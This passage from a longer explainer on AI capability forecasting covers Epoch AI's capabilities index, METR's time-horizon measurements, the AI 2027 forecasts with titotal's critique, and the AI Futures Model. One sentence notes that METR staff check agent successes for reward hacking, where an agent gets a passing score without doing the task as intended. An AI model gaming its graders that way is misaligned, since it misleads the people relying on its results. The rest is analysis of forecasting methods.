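Real results never fit together so neatly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the total squared error. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the fit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to zero. They also set its slope to 1.

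The index also stays useful for longer than any benchmark in it. WinoGrande can't distinguish between recent models, because nearly all of them would get top marks, but it still helps to place models from a few years ago on the scale, and harder benchmarks do the same for later models. This continues to work as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks and enough models take both the old and the new ones. The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, the results give little indication of how hard the tasks are. Ho and colleagues think that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty in these cases.

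They also used the average score on each benchmark instead of the results on individual questions, which are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index without adding any new information. *BenchMIRT*, a 2026 method from the research institute Ai2, uses results on individual questions to find out which abilities a benchmark measures, and may help with this problem where such data exist.

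### The growth estimate and the forecast

On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, so a year of progress about equals the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The formula contains no dates or compute figures, so the roughly straight line in a plot of capability against time did not come from an assumption about either.

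Extending the line gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, while adding three years of growth to GPT-5's own score gives 4.3. The forecast gain over the best models of late 2025 is three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for the causes of the trend. A slowdown in computing growth would make it too high, and AI systems that speed up AI research would make it too low.

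They also tried to separate two of those causes, training compute and better algorithms. In each of three Llama generations, Meta had trained several models with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, which showed how much compute alone contributes. They attributed the remaining improvement across frontier models to better algorithms. On their central estimate, algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing, so progress would slow by somewhat less than half. However, the three Llama generations gave quite different results, and the plausible range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

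The forecast of 4.4 is for general capability, so getting a benchmark score from it requires converting it with the formula. The formula works fairly well for most benchmarks with plenty of data, explaining an average of 81% of the variation in scores on those with more than 40 results. SWE-bench Verified is an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than its general capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a benchmark of image-based geography, Google's models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

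Ho and colleagues mention an analysis of almost the same data in which Epoch AI found a second component. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This matters for agents because much of the work on them concerns code. Ho and colleagues suggest that when a benchmark depends on such a special skill, extending the benchmark's own trend may be better than using the index. Epoch AI has since added separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, according to its *Overview*.

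### The current index and its relatives

The published index now combines 41 benchmarks and uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Judging by those two models, one unit on the original scale corresponds very roughly to 25 or 30 points.

In 2026 Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 147, with a 90% interval from about 145 to 148.5. A difference of ten points between models is therefore well outside the noise, but a difference of one or two may not reflect a real difference in capability.

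The new version has trouble with perfect scores. Its statistics use the logarithm of the share of a benchmark that a model gets wrong, and zero has no logarithm, so the program records a perfect score as 99.9% (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of this number affects the results. The effect should be largest for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores and the most influence on a forecast.

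Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. The methods summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the company used it in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, with both internal and public benchmarks. Internal benchmarks are less likely to leak into training data, and a company can add harder ones whenever it needs them. But outsiders can't recompute a score that relies on them.

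METR had inside access and drew on the AECI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main finding, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), was that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its overall conclusions, so other researchers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

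METR also has its own index, the MCI, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). This update covers public models and also reports on time horizons. It focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development, a narrower subject than the ECI's. The three indices use different tests, and there is no reason to expect a point on one to equal a point on another.

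### What a rise of ten points means

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best model will gain ten ECI points next year. Epoch AI says the number has no meaning by itself. The forecaster can explain it by comparison, since ten points is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Someone who has used both models will have some sense of that difference. But as Ho and colleagues point out, such impressions are vague, and no one can use them to work out which tasks a model two or three such steps ahead would be able to do.

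A conversion into benchmark scores is more concrete, but there is a different answer for every benchmark. The *Methodology* page compares two that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, and different slopes:

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 140 | Expected score at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |

The same ten-point rise adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The gain also depends on the starting score. By the same formula, a rise from 160 to 170 would add about 11 percentage points on WeirdML and only 4 on ARC-AGI, because models would already be solving almost all the puzzles.

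It is also doubtful that ten points represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this equality comes from the formula and not from the models. The S-shaped curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. That is a convention, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. If every benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where nobody can say whether the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

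The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the use. Even by the essay's own account, the choice of curve alone makes little difference to the overall picture. A forecaster who predicts the index and then converts it into a benchmark score only needs the trend to continue on the chosen scale; the points need not represent equal amounts of anything. The choice of scale will rarely change a one-year forecast much, but it might change a forecast of three or more years, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another and the data do not show which scale to extend.

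It matters much more to someone who reads the chart directly and concludes that AI is improving at a steady rate. The choice of benchmarks adds to the difficulty, because their makers pick tasks that separate the current models, and so the tests change along with the capabilities they measure.

Many readers would find working time easier to understand than any of these scores. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a ten-point gain would have meant tasks about four times as long.

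## Extrapolating the length of task an agent can complete

An agent's time horizon, a measure developed by METR, is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. Forecasters plot the time horizons of successive frontier models against their release dates and extend the trend line.

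### The case for human working time

The method's greatest strength is that it measures tasks by how long they take people. A manager can compare "two hours of a programmer's work" with what an actual team does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this link to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart.

Working time also covers a wide range. The tasks in METR's first suite took people between one second and 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000. GPT-2 and o3 can therefore be measured on the same scale, although hardly any ordinary benchmark could distinguish both of them from models of similar ability.

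Task length should matter if, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues, agents usually have the knowledge for each step but fail more often at stringing many steps together. The data fit this idea well. When the paper averages success rates over all its models, the logarithm of the time humans need for a task accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in success between tasks.

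The logarithm of the 50% horizon has risen almost in a straight line with release date. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the method did not build this regularity in.

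### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

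| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, aiming for a 30-fold gain |

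Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, it is

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

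This is the same S-shaped curve that forecasters fit to benchmark scores, except that the horizontal axis shows task length. A higher value of a means a more capable agent. The slope b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Suppose an agent has a = 3 and b = 0.5, with time in minutes:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 95% |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 88% |
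| 16 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1 | 27% |
| 17 hours | −2 | 12% |

At a 50% chance of success, the log-odds are zero, so 0.5 × log₂(time) must equal 3. Then log₂(time) is 6, and the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At an 80% chance, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Then log₂(time) is about 3.23, and the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes.

The two horizons are far apart because the agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The time a task takes a human only roughly predicts whether an agent can do it, so agents fail at some ten-minute tasks and succeed at some four-hour ones. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2 to the power of 1.39/b, which is 6.8 for this agent. A steeper curve, with a = 6 and b = 1, would have the same 50% horizon of 64 minutes but an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between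 4 and 6 in real models.

The curve is fitted to all tasks at once, so failures on trivial tasks also flatten it. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong discussion, raises the possibility that failures on tasks shorter than a minute lowered that model's 80% horizon.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can also be expressed in calendar time. A successor to the agent in the example with twice the horizon and the same slope would complete 64-minute tasks 62% of the time. Raising the success rate on those tasks from 50% to 80% would take 2.8 doublings, or about 19 months if horizons double every seven months. Many uses need still higher reliability, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

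### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not how long an agent can work unattended, as people often assume. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than a person would, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent could also run for a whole day and have a horizon of ten minutes, if it made no progress that day.

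An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

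The meaning of a two-hour horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them, and the people it times are new to the material, like freelancers or recent hires. Someone who already knows a project works much faster. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. For work of that kind, a two-hour horizon would correspond to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. Horizons also differ greatly between subjects, and METR expects those for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

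### The first estimate: seven months

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks, supplied 97 that took people from one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven. The researchers wrote the other 66, each a single step lasting 30 seconds or less, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have failed at nearly everything longer. They ran 12 frontier models about eight times on each task.

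The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than the horizon of any single model. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the line hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) independently supports this view. Different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although they could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

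The researchers read the records of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work. The later o1 did this in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the counts are only a rough guide to which weaknesses went away.

A work month is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon, so the horizon would have to double about 6.5 times to reach it. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, that would take 3.7 years from April 2025, until around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. The estimate based on o3 falls early in that range because o3 was already above the long-run trend, which hints that growth had sped up.

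### Time Horizon 1.1 and the end of the first suite

In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and used estimates for the other 26. The longest tasks largely determine where a strong agent's success curve crosses 50%, so the horizons of the best models now depended heavily on these estimates.

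The new suite changed the trend as well as the individual results:

| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row means little, because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The faster growth in the second row comes from measuring largely the same models with different tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. In a three-year forecast, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, and one of 131 days multiplies it by about 330.

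Changing the task suite narrowed the uncertainty for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the interval was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for that model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

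When an agent solves nearly every task in a suite, the confidence interval for its time horizon typically extends much further above the estimate than below it. The horizon is the task length at which the agent fails half the time, so estimating it requires many tasks that the agent fails. If the agent solved every task, the suite could not be used to measure its horizon. METR estimates the uncertainty by resampling tasks from the suite with replacement and refitting the curve thousands of times. When the agent fails only a few tasks, some samples omit most of them, and the horizon estimated from those samples is much higher.

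These are the estimates for some notable models, with 95% intervals:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

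All the values except the last are the January figures. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its later values may differ a little. The intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily, so the table is much better evidence for the growth from minutes to hours than for the ranking of any two models released a few months apart.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the model was the last on the original chart.

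### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues made the horizon measurable again by using longer tasks, known as TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results, drawing partly on reporting by The Information. The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also introduced tasks that require judgement, on which agents did much worse.

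Faisal gives no interval for the 40-hour work week, and the figure is best treated as rough because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. It fits the earlier measurements. Going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40 hours is a 7.5-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes ten and a half months, from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025 to early October 2026.

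A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the seven months in the first paper. But it lies between the doubling times METR had already found in January, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November result therefore confirms that the faster pace of recent years has continued, but it is not evidence of a further acceleration during 2026.

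For a forecaster, the choice between the recent rate and the long-run rate matters a great deal. Starting from 40 hours, the next milestones arrive as follows:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

At the recent rate, agents would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, a year before the start of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave. Even at the slower rate, applied to the new starting point, they would reach it near the beginning of 2028. Agents have already progressed so far that the original forecast now looks too late unless growth drops well below its long-run average.

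### What the measurements cost

This method needs more expensive data than any other method of forecasting agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeded, so the researchers could not use nearly half of those attempts to estimate task length.

Each new suite requires more human work as the horizon grows, because it must contain tasks that the best agents fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR has to build longer tasks because agents are improving rapidly and most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that people typically make about four attempts at each task. At that rate, thirty 40-hour tasks would require 4,800 hours of skilled work, almost twice as much as the whole first suite,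 and thirty 160-hour tasks would require 19,200 hours.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and so do the paid hours needed to time people on each new task. Timing a month-long task also takes at least a month, during which the horizon of the best agents grows by a fifth. Baselines measured by timing people cannot keep pace with this growth for long, which is presumably why estimates have replaced them for the longest tasks.

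Estimating how long tasks take people is much cheaper than timing them, but it can distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, for which engineers had estimated how long each problem would take someone who had already spent a few hours with the code. Time horizons on that benchmark doubled in around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suggest that the estimates may have been too low, particularly for the easier problems. That would widen the range of task lengths, so the same improvement in the agents would count as more doublings.

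METR first chooses a scaffold for each model using a separate set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite. These runs should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR skips some models entirely because it lacks capacity. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

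Outsiders can check much of this because METR publishes its results and analysis code. Nguyen and Fithian used them to recalculate the horizons, as did ErnestScribbler. Adding a new model is harder because METR keeps some tasks private to stop them from leaking into training data. Forecasters without METR's resources can extrapolate the existing trend but mostly have to wait for METR to measure new models.

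### Whether a month-long task is one task

The measure assumes that length itself makes a task harder. METR therefore excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. METR's model of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where every fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

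Cotra doubts that this distinction survives as tasks get longer. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and several people could not usefully share the work, because each action depends on everything before it. Writing a simple browser game takes a day, and its parts still affect one another constantly. But several people can build separate parts of a month-long software project at the same time, and a written plan may even improve the result. Projects that take years of work are almost always divided into milestones and spread over a team. There may be very few year-long tasks that, like debugging a failing test, cannot usefully be divided. Cotra tentatively offers one example, a mathematician who struggles with a single conjecture for a year.

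If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent would not need a one-year horizon to complete a one-year project. Cotra considers an extreme version of this idea, in which agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks can make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the project and others would carry out the parts, relying on good records instead of a shared memory of the whole. The horizon would then stop being a useful measure soon after it reached a few weeks, because agents would need little further improvement to handle much longer projects.

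An agent must still be reliable when a project is divided into parts. Suppose a month's work consists of 20 day-long pieces, and a single unrepaired failure ruins the whole. An agent would need about a 97% chance of success on each piece to complete half of such projects. The scenario depends on agents being able to test each piece and redo the ones that fail. They are well suited to this when a clear test exists, because they are cheap to run and do not tire of retrying as people do.

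In early 2026, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform. These jobs would have taken a person weeks or months, far longer than any horizon METR had measured at the time. However, they were all extremely well specified, much more so than most month-long projects. An agent writing a compiler, for example, can immediately check whether the compiler translates a program correctly.

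Cotra expects the extreme version probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive understanding of the whole that no list of assignments can convey. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers could do without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. In that case, the horizon still measures the length of the hardest piece that cannot be divided, which may be much shorter than the project.

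This objection is especially important now that the best agents can complete tasks about a week long, close to the lengths at which Cotra expects the concept to become doubtful. A forecast of a one-month horizon in 2027 could refer to agents that can manage a month of interdependent decisions, or to agents that do many two-day tasks and keep good notes. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time that a large team of people would need. A project that takes one person a month but a team only three days would count as three days, while the mathematician's year would hardly shrink.

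## Modelling how AI development itself will proceed

A line fitted to past time horizons reflects a change in the causes of progress only after the trend has changed. The alternative is to forecast those causes, such as computing budgets, research staff and algorithms, and calculate the trend in capability from them.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points to possible shortages of chips, energy, investment and recruits, which would slow progress, and to the automation of AI research, which would speed it up.

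In the simplest models of AI development, progress has one main cause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the observation that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew roughly exponentially between 2018 and 2025. The paper treats the growth rate of the time horizon as proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute starts growing half as fast, a horizon doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

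More ambitious models also need an estimate of how much progress a given level of capability requires. They usually measure progress in effective compute, the training compute that today's methods would need to produce an equally capable model. If a company triples its training compute and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute grows sixfold. Cotra's 2020 report set its target by estimating the compute needed to train something like a human brain, and gave a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the automation of research and gave 2040 for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than Davidson expected, and with current figures the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

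### The AI 2027 forecast and its two methods

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent. The modelling behind its early part comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

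Their first method extends the time horizon. The best public model then had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the forecasters put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. Each of them judged what horizon a superhuman coder would need. They gave 40% to 45% probability to superexponential growth, meaning growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. With a work year of 2,000 hours, their central estimates work out as follows:

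| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 10 work years | 1.5 work months |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16 | 10 |
| Time at 4.5 months per doubling | 73 months | 45 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less | 37 months | 29 months |

The simulation then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap, and shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

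They preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when agents saturate RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks, and adds time for everything that separates such an agent from one that can do the real job. The table gives the median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress. The column for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combines the views of two professional forecasters.

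| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The table shows why they differ. FutureSearch expected month-long tasks to arrive slightly sooner than the other two did, but thought agents would need three to six times as long to learn to work from a vague description without tests. Knowing this is much more useful than knowing only that the forecasters disagree about a date. However, the numbers are mostly guesses. Lifland's 80% interval for the time agents would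 need to learn to work without tests ran from less than a month to almost four years.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the scenario, giving the gaps argument as the main reason he moved his median forecast for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025.

### titotal's critique and the reply

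In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the forecast's code. The most damaging finding concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the times form a series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median forecast for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The 10% figure largely determined the result, yet the simulation included no uncertainty about it.

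titotal also ran the assumed research speed-up backwards in time. The formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%. In the second method, the published curve for RE-Bench scores did not feed into the simulation at all. The code used saturation dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

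The broader objection was that the data could not support so many assumptions. METR's chart had 11 points, while titotal counted nine parameters in the first method and about five more in the second. titotal also fitted two curves with only three parameters each to the points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland replied to titotal's critique on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty and accepted several corrections, including that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical output. But they defended using judgement where data are missing, because the alternative was to leave out factors they considered highly relevant. They also defended superexponential growth in principle, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than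 going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Finally, they argued that a flawed model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available, since others can then criticise and improve it.

titotal was right about the curve. A formula that produces the milestone within four years from any starting point is not drawing its answer from measurements of agents. The reply is right that a plain exponential is also an assumption, but that supports showing a wide range of results and does little for the particular curve. Lifland's revised version, which made the 10% figure uncertain, moved the medians for the two methods to 2029 and 2030.

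Another error was later found in the forecasters' code. If AI currently makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, they meant to assume a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this shifted the median forecast by about nine months.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates a leading AI company. The simulation repeats a loop:

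1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the company's coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
2. The extra coding labour lets the company run experiments faster, with diminishing returns. By default, four times as much labour working in parallel counts as only about twice as much. The supply of compute for experiments is a further limit.
3. The value of the experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from results. AI systems gradually take over this work too.
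4. Experiments and taste together make the software more efficient, although each further gain is harder to find.
5. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. At that point, the company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in research taste, so the company no longer needs them.

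After that, AI progress may speed up further progress. Under Lifland's parameters, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling from taste alone takes 20% longer than the last, so further acceleration has to come from extra compute or better coding.

With Lifland's central parameters, the new model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive at the end of 2031, about five years later than the superexponential version of the old time-horizon method. Two of those years came from early automation having a smaller effect in the new model, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns to research. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments added about a year each. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that improvements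 to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

### How an anchor sets the target

The loop shows how fast effective compute grows, but not how much of it an Automated Coder needs. The forecaster estimates that amount using an anchor, a measurable quantity that rises with effective compute, and tries to guess the anchor's value at the milestone.

The first anchor was METR's time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best agents have an 80% horizon of five hours, that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work year (2,000 hours), and that each doubling of the horizon has required tripling effective compute. Going from 5 hours to 2,000 takes 8.6 doublings, so the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute has grown by a factor of 3^8.6, or about 13,000. At a steady tenfold growth per year, that would take 4.1 years, but in the model the growth rate changes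 as compute growth slows and automation increases.

The final forecasts also adjust for what the model leaves out. In December Kokotajlo moved the model's date for the Automated Coder back a year, to 2030. Lifland moved it from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward again in April. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the listed reasons concerned the time horizon. METR's new task suite showed faster growth, newly tested models continued that trend, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus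 4.6 so impressive.

The last change shows this anchor's weakness, which is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. Lifland's 80% interval in 2025 ran from one month to 1,200 years. That range spans nearly 14 doublings, which would take more than four and a half years at four months each. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow superexponentially as effective compute rises. In December, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the projected arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, under Kokotajlo's parameters.

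### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, lead author of the first time-horizon paper, responded to these problems by building a model that doesn't use the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8 and describes its assumptions as deliberately conservative. Kwa found that the assumption about superexponential growth could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

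The simpler model has two equations. The first gives the speed at which software efficiency S improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

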